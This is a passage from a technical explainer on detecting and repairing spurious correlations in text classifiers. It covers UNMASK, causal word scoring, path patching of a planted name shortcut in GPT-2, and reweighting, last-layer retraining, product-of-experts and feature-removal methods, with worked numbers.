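UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, combines statistical tests with counterfactual edits. First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that the task doesn't require. Each proposal includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, so a pattern can involve length or the overlap between two sentences, as well as particular words. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. For MNLI, 172 of 625 proposals remained after the system removed duplicates and proposals with faulty code.

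The system then applies Fisher's exact test to each combination of pattern and label. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the one in the data. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for that number. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

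p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/m

and accepts that result and all those ranked above it. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%.

Surviving patterns must also pass on the held-out 30% of texts, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. UNMASK ranks those that pass by a score that gives equal weight to the odds ratio, the share of the label's texts that contain the pattern, and the share of texts with the pattern that carry the label, then keeps the top ten. The "always" and "never" pattern ranked first, although it covered only 1% of contradictions.

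The ten patterns then go through the screening described above, which uses cases where the pattern and the label disagree. The final test uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites each text, the Python code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

In one pair about temples in Nepal, the first sentence stated that Hindu and Buddhist temples may both take the pagoda form. The second denied this "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the second to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". This edit removed four of the ten patterns, but the sentences still contradict each other.

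Ravuru and Srivastava count a model as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the pattern's label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Mean change in BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| They share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
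| Shared words make up over 40% of all their different words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Only one contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| The second contains a negative word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Both contain words such as "all" or "never", but only one contains a negative one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
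| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

("Entailment" means that the second sentence follows from the first.)

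The odds ratio predicts these results poorly. The largest changes came from word overlap, whose odds ratios are among the lowest. The two models were also trained on the same data and tested on the same edited texts, yet three patterns affected only BERT. One of these, the pattern that begins with "there", "was", "is" or "are", had an odds ratio of 5.39, but 78 edited pairs produced almost no change in RoBERTa (t = −0.11).

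There is only weak evidence that models ignore the pattern with an odds ratio of 10, although it looks like an even better example of an ignored correlation. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that count as used. The change failed the significance test because only 27 distinct pairs were available. The mean change was 0.316 standard deviations, so |t| was 0.316 × √27 = 1.64 (p = 0.11). With 100 pairs, the same mean change would have given 3.16 and passed easily. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. They still lean towards thinking that the models don't use the pattern, but it would be safer to call the result inconclusive.

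The edits have weaknesses too. The Python code's list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the Nepal edit passed the check even though it kept a negation. Edits like this could make a model look less dependent on negation than it is. Removing several patterns at once can make a model look more dependent on a pattern than it is, because a change caused by one pattern may be attributed to another.

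An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer examined 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had weakened the original relationship, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten softened a contradiction enough that the model correctly lowered its probability by 50 points, the mean change would be −5 points even if the other edits had no effect. This could account for much of the effect of some contradiction patterns on BERT. However, the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's probabilities for three of those patterns, so faulty edits are less likely to explain BERT's results for those three.

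### Why the sentiment models passed

For the BERT film-review models, in which UNMASK found no patterns that the models used, the system selected ten patterns from SST-2 and ten from IMDB, a collection of longer reviews. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough texts to be tested. On average, removing a pattern lowered the probability of its label by 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 points in IMDB.

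The selected patterns were lists of words and phrases such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". An edit had to remove these while keeping a positive review positive, so other praise had to remain. If GPT-4o changes "a superb film" to "a film I would gladly see again", a good sentiment model should make nearly the same prediction. The result therefore means the models didn't depend on those particular words when other evidence of the same sentiment remained.

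Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome because sentiment words express what the label records. But they overstate the result when they also describe the patterns as correlations "that models have learned to ignore". A model could rely heavily on "superb" in a review with no other praise and still pass the test. The result also doesn't rule out other shortcuts, since no country or director was among the selected patterns.

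The test can show that a model depends on a pattern, but not that the dependence is a fault. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models depended on all ten selected patterns when the edits could remove several at once. These included religious and ethnic terms, but the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. An insult is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

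### Telling "Spielberg" from "wonderful"

Wang and Culotta tried to make that distinction automatically. They trained logistic regression models on film reviews, book reviews and two collections of toxic or harmless messages, and selected the words with the largest weights. For each sentence containing such a word, they searched for a sentence without it in which the surrounding words were as similar as possible. They then averaged the difference between the two labels:

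τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here s is one of the N sentences that contain the word w, s* is its closest match, and y is 1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one.

For example, a positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie that". This pair contributes 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive sentence about Spielberg's direction matched another about the direction of someone called Kevin, which was also positive, so the pair contributes 0 to the sum for "Spielberg".

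Good matches don't always exist, so this average can mislead. Wang and Culotta therefore labelled a few hundred words by hand as spurious or genuine and trained a second classifier to distinguish them. Its inputs included the average difference and how similar the matched sentences were. Its AUC for ranking spurious words above genuine ones ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 across the four collections, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

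The second classifier also worked on new subjects. After training on words from book reviews, it correctly rated "Spielberg", "Russian" and "culture" as probably spurious in film reviews, and "wonderful" and "refreshing" as less likely to be spurious. Many of its mistakes involved words too rare to have good matches. The classifier can help an auditor decide which words to examine first, but it compares labels in the data and doesn't test how a model's output changes when a word changes.

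Averaging the effect of one word can also make a genuine word look spurious. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous", where replacing "excellent" would probably leave the sentence positive because "marvelous" remains. In the paper's measurements on book reviews, a positive word had an average effect of 0.547 on the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones.

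Cheng and colleagues use two other quantities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a positive sentence containing the word would stop being positive without it. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a negative sentence without the word would become positive if it contained the word. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word in a given context and p₀ the probability without it. For a word that can only make a sentence more positive,

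necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

With invented probabilities for the word "excellent", the difference looks like this:

| Context | p₀ | p₁ | Effect (p₁ − p₀) | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This movie is …" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| "This movie is … and marvelous" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The second positive word cuts both the effect and the necessity of "excellent" by about four fifths but leaves its sufficiency unchanged. Cheng and colleagues rank words by necessity and sufficiency together. In their tests on three collections of reviews, this ranking separated genuine from spurious words better than four methods based on average effects, including matching.

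Their formulas assume that a word never pushes the label in the opposite direction, which fails for "excellent" in "not excellent". Negation also causes another problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) shows that a feature can be necessary for a label without being sufficient. For example, removing a negative word from a contradiction may end the contradiction, but adding one to another sentence pair needn't create one. This helps explain why "nobody" was hard to classify under Eisenstein's criterion.

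The same distinction applies to tests of a model. UNMASK removes a pattern to test whether it is necessary for the prediction. The insertion test by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a test of sufficiency, and might well have shown that "superb" can produce a positive prediction on its own. A thorough check would include both kinds of test.

### Following a name through the model

All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and looked for the parts of the model that used it. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and inserted one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. They picked the two actors arbitrarily and called them the Good and the Bad actor.

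The model learned to rely on the actors' names when they appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. It classified 84.1% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54.3% with the Bad actor's name. For negative reviews, the Good actor's name lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Even a name in 0.1% of the reviews, with one in five of its appearances under the opposite label, lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. These shortcuts were far rarer than the strings that Zhang and colleagues planted, so a pattern can be too rare for a rule-extraction method to detect and still lower accuracy considerably.

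To find out where this happened, Eshuijs and colleagues used a technique called path patching:

1. Run the model on a positive review containing the Bad actor's name and record the gap between its scores for the two labels.
2. Replace the name with a random one of the same length, run the model again and store the internal values.
3. Return to the first review, replace the values of one component with the stored ones, and see how much the gap changes.

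A component matters to the shortcut if replacing its values changes the gap a lot. The largest changes came from a few *attention heads*, which move information from one position in a text to another. The most important was head 2 in layer 11. Earlier parts of the model, especially in the first layer, add information to the actor's name. The attention heads then carry a signal for one label from the name to the position where the model gives its answer. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model in effect picks a label before processing the whole review.

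They checked this by copying only the values along this route from a review with the Bad actor's name into the same review with a random name. On positive reviews, the Bad actor's name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and the copied values alone lowered it by 11.0. On negative reviews, the name had raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the copied values alone raised it by 11.4. The route therefore accounts for more than half, but not all, of the shortcut's effect.

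Switching off the heads gave stronger evidence. A misleading name had lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but with the heads off it lowered accuracy by only 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The heads were therefore important to the shortcut but barely needed for the rest of the task.

Eshuijs and colleagues also turned the finding into a search tool, which scores each word by how much label information the influential heads take from it. On reviews without planted names, it picked out ratings such as "4/10". It can mislead when a model gathers information from a whole sentence at its final full stop, because it then gives the high score to the full stop instead of the words that supplied the information. They studied only actors' names in GPT-2. Other shortcuts may pass through different parts of a model, and in other models later heads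 may compensate for those that are switched off.

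## Resampling and reweighting the training data

If a shortcut comes from how the training texts were collected, the most direct fix is to change the collection or how much each text counts. In the invented restaurant example, "Portuguese" lowered the predicted rating only because most reviews containing the word came from a complaints site, while most other reviews did not. The company can correct this without collecting new reviews by weighting the existing ones differently.

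| Source | Contains "Portuguese" | Reviews | Weight | Weighted count | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints site | Yes | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 2 |
| General site | Yes | 100 | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Complaints site | No | 1,600 | 1.19 | 1,900 | 2 |
| General site | No | 7,900 | 0.96 | 7,600 | 4 |

The weighted averages are now the same with and without the word:

(100 × 2 + 400 × 4) / 500 = 3.6

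(1,900 × 2 + 7,600 × 4) / 9,500 = 3.6

A model trained on the weighted reviews has no reason to lower a rating when it sees "Portuguese", so the rule disappears.

### Where the weights come from

Let s be the source of a text, and let a record whether the text contains the word. P(s | a) is the source's share of the texts with that value of a. The aim is to give each source the same target share q(s) in both groups, and this weight does so:

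w(s, a) = q(s) / P(s | a)

If a group has n texts, source s supplies n × P(s | a) of them. Multiplying by the weight turns this into n × q(s). The target shares add up to 1, so the group's total weight is still n. In the example the target is the overall mix of 20% complaints and 80% general reviews. The weights for reviews with the word are therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8/0.2 = 4. During training, each text's penalty is multiplied by its weight:

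(1/N) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The weights remove only the part of the gap that comes from the mixture of sites. If customers on both sites rated Portuguese restaurants 0.3 stars lower, that difference would remain after weighting. Any target mixture removes the effect of the sites if it is the same for both groups, but it should resemble the texts the model will be used on. A company that will run the model only on the general site could leave out the complaints site's reviews by setting that site's target to zero.

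Weighting has a cost in precision, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The 500 reviews with the word have an effective size of 500² / (400 × 0.25² + 100 × 4²) = 154, so their weighted average is about as uncertain as an average of 154 equally weighted reviews. The other 9,500 reviews still have an effective size of about 9,430. Each general review that mentions Portuguese food counts as much as 16 complaints, so a few wrong ratings among those 100 reviews could create a new rule. If the general site had no such reviews, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

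### Balancing the source or the label

Another approach ignores where the texts came from and balances the labels directly. For a text with label y, the weight is

w(y, a) = P(y) / P(y | a)

Suppose that half of all film reviews are negative, but 45 of the 50 that mention Afghanistan are negative. Among these 50, each negative review gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each positive review a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so both labels have a total weight of 25. The word then no longer predicts the label, and this doesn't require knowing why the imbalance arose. However, the weighting reduces the effective size of the 50 reviews to 18.

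The formula also works on words that should affect the label, which is a problem. Suppose restaurant reviews containing "delicious" average one star more than other reviews on each site. Balancing the sources would preserve this difference because it exists within each site, but balancing the ratings would erase it, and the model would learn that "delicious" does not predict a higher rating. Label balancing is therefore safe only for patterns that should have no effect on the label, such as a country's name in a film review.

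Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to making label balance a general goal. They argue that balancing single words is not enough, because a model can learn pairs of words instead. In their example, the training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word is balanced between the two labels, yet a model could memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this but leave the model nothing to learn from. They add that models, like people, need default assumptions about what a text leaves out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. They accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations, which may be enough for an auditor with one suspicious word.

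Another option is to balance the labels within each source, so that the source doesn't predict the label. *When More is Less* (2023) tested this on data from pairs of hospitals by equalising the share of patients with a disease across the two hospitals. This often improved results for the worst-served group of patients, but not always, partly because balancing meant discarding cases. Balancing helped more consistently when the size of the dataset stayed constant.

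### Adding the missing texts

Collecting the missing texts avoids both extreme weights and discarded data. Dixon, Li and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) for a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of comments were toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

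The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity terms. They assumed these passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

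The classifier's AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on 77,000 artificial sentences that combined many identity terms with toxic and harmless wording. On ordinary comments it barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered the AUC on the artificial sentences to 0.946, so the choice of passages mattered, not just the extra data. But the gain is small, and an AUC for all terms together doesn't show how much the scores for "gay" improved.

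Language models can now write the missing texts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses SNLI, where the second sentence contradicts the first whenever it contains "nobody is". For examples with such phrases, GPT-5 mini changed the first sentence slightly so that a different label became correct, and left the second sentence alone. If the original pair is "A boy in a large pool" and "Nobody is in a pool", describing the pool as empty would turn the contradiction into an entailment. Two language models had to approve each rewrite. In the resulting validation set, exactly half of the pairs with "nobody is" are contradictions.

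Román Jaimes measured how often a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, gave the right answer to both an original example and its rewrite. Further training on the originals and rewrites raised this consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1% because the model lost some of what it had learned before. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, drawn afresh for each pass through the data, raised accuracy to 88.4% and kept consistency at 81.0%. The training and test rewrites came from the same procedure, so part of the gain could reflect familiarity with GPT-5 mini's style of editing.

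Rewriting can also replace existing texts. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) finds texts whose words and word positions differ most from those of texts with other labels, and has GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them until texts with different labels look more alike on the surface. This requires no list of suspicious words, and it raised F1 by 6.5% on MNLI and SNLI compared with other methods that need no such list. But without information about which words are spurious, the method has the "delicious" problem. It may be a reasonable choice for sentence pairs, where a single word should rarely determine the label, but a poor one for sentiment.

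### Dropping surplus texts

Dropping texts is the simplest way to balance a collection. In the restaurant example, the company could keep all 100 general reviews that mention Portuguese food and a random 25 of the 400 complaints. That gives the 80:20 mix with 125 reviews, fewer than the effective sample size of 154 that weighting leaves.

Researchers usually judge such repairs by *worst-group accuracy*. They divide the test texts into groups by label and pattern, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest:

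worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / texts in g)

The six standard groups in MNLI combine the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction can score well on average and still do badly on the rare pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction.

Balancing these groups by dropping texts can remove most of the training data. The smallest group in MNLI's training data, entailments with a negative word, has 1,521 pairs out of about 206,000. Cutting every group to that size leaves 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the data.

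Even so, dropping texts can work better than weighting them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found on image data that increasing network size lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group with weighting but raised it with dropping. A likely reason is that a large network can memorise the few rare examples. Its penalty on them is then close to zero, so a large weight changes little. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that plain dropping or weighting matched much more elaborate methods. They also found that knowing each text's group matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

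### Retraining only the last layer

A network may need very few balanced examples if it has already learned the relevant features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with pictures of land birds and waterbirds. They trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced those backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background.

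Their repair, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps everything the network has learned except the last layer, which combines its internal features into an answer:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Assemble a small set in which every group is equally large.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced set, which amounts to logistic regression.

To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights.

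They also tested DFR on two text datasets, using BERT as the network. In CivilComments, comments are labeled toxic or harmless, and researchers combine these two labels with eight identities that a comment may mention, such as "female", "black" or "Muslim", to form 16 overlapping groups. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Training a whole model on equally large groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of only 68.9% on MNLI, perhaps because it discards so much data.

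DFR needs a group label for each text in the balanced set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call this a serious practical obstacle for DFR and several other methods for repairing image models, since labelling groups by hand is often infeasible. They also found that developers cannot reliably choose between models or settings when the validation data has very few examples from the rare groups.

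### Estimating the groups from a model's mistakes

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Towards Robust Text Classification*, get around the missing group labels by guessing them. Their method, the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), also retrains only the last layer, and weights each text by the inverse of how common its pattern is among texts with the same label:

w(y, a) = 1 / (K × P(a | y))

Here K is the number of values the pattern can take, which is 2 if it is either present or absent. Only 1,521 of MNLI's 68,897 entailments contain a negative word, so each of these would get a weight of 22.6, and the other entailments would get 0.51. These weights balance the pattern within each label. By Bayes' rule, P(a)/P(a | y) = P(y)/P(y | a), so they differ from weights that balance the label within each pattern only by a factor that depends on the pattern. CCR's weights would therefore erase a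 genuine association in the same way.

P(a | y) is unknown without group labels, so CCR first trains an ordinary model. For each label, it treats the texts this model classifies correctly as the common group and the texts it misclassifies as the rare group. CCR also tries to make the internal features independent of one another, and favours features that are both necessary and sufficient for the right answer.

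Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 70.7% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 75.2% on MNLI, slightly above DFR's results with known groups. Average accuracy fell by about two points on each. The weights account for only part of the gain. On a set of Yelp reviews that a language model had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, the weights alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7%, while the full method reached 88.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A weakness of guessing the groups is that a model also makes mistakes on mislabelled and very difficult texts, and CCR would give those extra weight.

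### Product of experts

The methods so far choose weights before the final round of training. A *product of experts* adjusts each text's influence as training proceeds, with the help of a second, deliberately simple model that sees only the suspicious patterns. During training, the two models' probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_bias(y | patterns in x)

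Training tries to make this combined prediction correct. The simple model is then removed, and the main model works alone.

MNLI shows why this helps. Of the training pairs with a negative word, 76% are contradictions and 10% are entailments, and a simple model would learn these shares. Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. The combined probability of the right label is then 0.76 for a contradiction with a negative word and 0.10 for an entailment with one. Training raises the main model's score for the right label in proportion to 1 minus this probability, which is 0.24 for the contradiction and 0.90 for the entailment. In ordinary training, it would be 0.67 for both. The main model therefore learns most from the pairs that the shortcut gets wrong.

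### Which repair works best

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these repairs on BERT and RoBERTa. They used the patterns that UNMASK had confirmed to sort the training texts into groups, so most of the repairs needed no human group labels. Besides DFR and product of experts, they tested these methods:

- DFR with full retraining, which uses the balanced groups to train the whole model.
- A weighted product of experts, which adds inverse-probability weights.
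- SCER, which constrains the model's internal representation and penalises errors in the worst group.
- JTT (Just Train Twice), which gives extra weight to texts that a first model got wrong.
- LEACE, which erases the patterns from the model's internal representation.

The measure for toxicity was worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. The sentence-pair models were trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first but follows from it only half the time. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that relies entirely on word overlap scores 50%.

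| Repair | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% | No gain | No gain |
| DFR with full retraining | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Weighted product of experts | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% | 59.6% | 75.3% |
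| JTT | Not tested | Not tested | 58.2% | 72.5% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% | 57.3% | 71.6% |

The best repair on each task did poorly on the other. DFR was the best on CivilComments, where it matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human group labels. On HANS it did no better than no repair, and it lowered BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points. The weighted product of experts was the best on HANS, where it raised BERT's score by 12.6 points, but it scored lowest of all the repairs on CivilComments.

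The gain on HANS is less impressive when the results are broken down. On pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT was right about 5% of the time without a repair and about 37% with the weighted product of experts, so it still failed on most of them. Results also varied widely between three training runs. On pairs that only rearrange the same words, accuracy averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 19 points.

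LEACE made a small gain on HANS but lowered BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. On HANS pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with more than 97% for every other repair.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of shortcut in each dataset. In CivilComments, identity words go mainly with one label, and BERT's internal features already separate toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer only has to use those features differently. The shortcuts in MNLI involve word overlap and negation across all three labels, and may be too complicated for a new last layer to undo. A new last layer also cannot add information that the rest of the network lacks, such as who thanked whom. A product of experts can change the whole network, but it assumes that a simple model captures the bias, an assumption that fits CivilComments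 less well.

Another of their measurements supports part of this account. After DFR, removing the confirmed patterns from MNLI texts changed BERT's predictions 62% less than before, compared with 52% less after product of experts. DFR therefore made BERT less dependent on the shortcuts without improving its performance on HANS.

But this account doesn't fit all the evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues' version of DFR raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by almost nine points, but Ravuru and Srivastava's lowered it from 62.1% to 37.9% for BERT. That group has only 87 test pairs, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced their groups on negation alone and fitted the new layer to held-out texts, which they found works much better than reusing training texts. Ravuru and Srivastava pooled groups for nine patterns and took them from the training data. The way they built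 the balanced set may therefore partly explain why DFR failed on sentence pairs.

They also applied the repairs to the sentiment words in IMDB reviews that BERT had not depended on. DFR lowered accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%, although balancing the labels on genuine evidence should reduce it. The drop was probably small because long reviews contain plenty of other evidence. On tweets, the same model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 75.3%. LEACE cut accuracy on the IMDB reviews to 72.2%. These figures come from one training run, but they suggest that mistaking a genuine pattern for a spurious one lowers accuracy far more with some repairs than with others.

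A higher worst-group accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake a model makes. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with three simpler selections, including a list of the ten single words most associated with the labels, all of them insults. With DFR, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, against 64.8% for the list of insults. With product of experts, the list of insults did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

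Compared with the average of the three simpler selections, product of experts with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about each of them, by up to 5.9 points. Weakening the link between identity words and toxicity means the model flags fewer harmless comments such as "I am a gay man", but it also lets through more abuse aimed at the people who write them. Accuracy averaged over these 16 groups was 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.7% without any repair. A developer therefore needs to check false alarms and missed abuse separately, and decide which matters more where the model will be used.

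## Removing the feature

Reweighting changes what a model learns about a word from the training texts. An auditor can instead stop the model from using the word by removing it from the texts, the rules or the model's internal representation. The main difficulty is that other words often carry much of the same information.

### Deleting a word and meeting its proxy

Suppose that "bacalhau", the Portuguese word for salt cod, occurs in 80% of the "Portuguese" reviews from each site and nowhere else. That makes 320 complaints and 80 general reviews. The company fits

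rating = a + b₁ × (contains "Portuguese") + b₂ × (contains "bacalhau")

Reviews with "Portuguese" average 2.40 stars whether or not they mention "bacalhau", so b₂ is 0 and b₁ is −1.26. An auditor reading these rules would see nothing wrong with "bacalhau".

If the company now deletes "Portuguese" from every review and refits the model, "bacalhau" becomes a proxy. The omitted-variable formula from statistics gives its new weight:

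new weight of the proxy = its old weight + removed weight × slope

The slope measures how much more common the removed word is in texts with the proxy than in texts without it. All 400 reviews with "bacalhau" contained "Portuguese", compared with 100 of the other 9,600, so the slope is 1 − 100/9,600 = 0.990. The new weight is therefore

0 + (−1.263) × 0.990 = −1.25

The averages confirm this:

(320 × 2 + 80 × 4) / 400 = 2.40

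(1,680 × 2 + 7,920 × 4) / 9,600 = 3.65

Deletion has helped only the 100 reviews that mention Portuguese food but not the fish. The other 400 still get a prediction of 2.40.

A looser proxy inherits less of the deleted word's weight. If "cod" occurred in half of the "Portuguese" reviews and a tenth of the others on each site, the slope would be 250/1,200 − 250/8,800 = 0.18, and "cod" would inherit a weight of only −0.23. But a model can combine many loose proxies, such as "cod", "Lisbon" and "port", which together may identify the "Portuguese" reviews almost as well as the deleted word did.

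The proxy gains its weight when the model is refitted. If the auditor sets b₁ to zero and changes nothing else, "bacalhau" keeps its weight of 0 and every review gets a prediction of 3.66. This works only because the original fit put all the weight on "Portuguese". Many training methods penalise large weights, which tends to spread weight across words that occur together, so a proxy may already have some. Editing a rule list has a similar problem. If someone deletes a CBA rule about "Portuguese", the texts it matched go to the next rule that fits, which could be about "bacalhau".

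### What survives in real texts

Employers who remove names from job applications face the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. They then deleted the names and merged gendered job titles, so that "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) became one neutral token.

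A simple word-based classifier could still identify which résumés the models had written for women, with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist that the models used more often for women. In GPT-4o-mini's résumés, the token that replaced "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) indicated that the résumé was for a man, so merging the two forms had hidden the gendered ending but not the choice of word.

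Proxies are not inevitable, however. The same procedure barely distinguished German from Turkish names, with an AUC of at most 0.58 for any model.

Sometimes a model can infer a removed feature almost as well from one proxy as from several. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. Gemini 3 Flash then identified which of four ethnic groups a candidate belonged to with a macro-F1 of 0.972. Keeping only the languages made little difference to the score, but removing them too lowered it to 0.130. Always naming the same group would score 0.10. The researchers chose these details to be recognisable stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't show how much one line of a résumé usually reveals.

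Removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy, even if the feature is equally common with every label, and can make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed this for linear models with more parameters than training examples.

### Masking words in training and in use

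Masking hides a word but keeps its place in the sentence. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, combined it with an automatic search for words to mask:

1. Run a BERT classifier on many texts and measure how much attention it gives each word when making a prediction. Each word's score is log I − λ/log(1 + c), where I is its normalised average attention, c is how often it occurs and λ sets the penalty for rare words.
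2. Score the same words on a second dataset for the same task, and keep those that matter much more on the first. "Good" matters for films and restaurants alike, but "Spielberg" matters only for films.
3. Replace each remaining word with close synonyms, and keep the word if this changes the classifier's accuracy. The reasoning is that synonyms of a genuine clue should support the same label.

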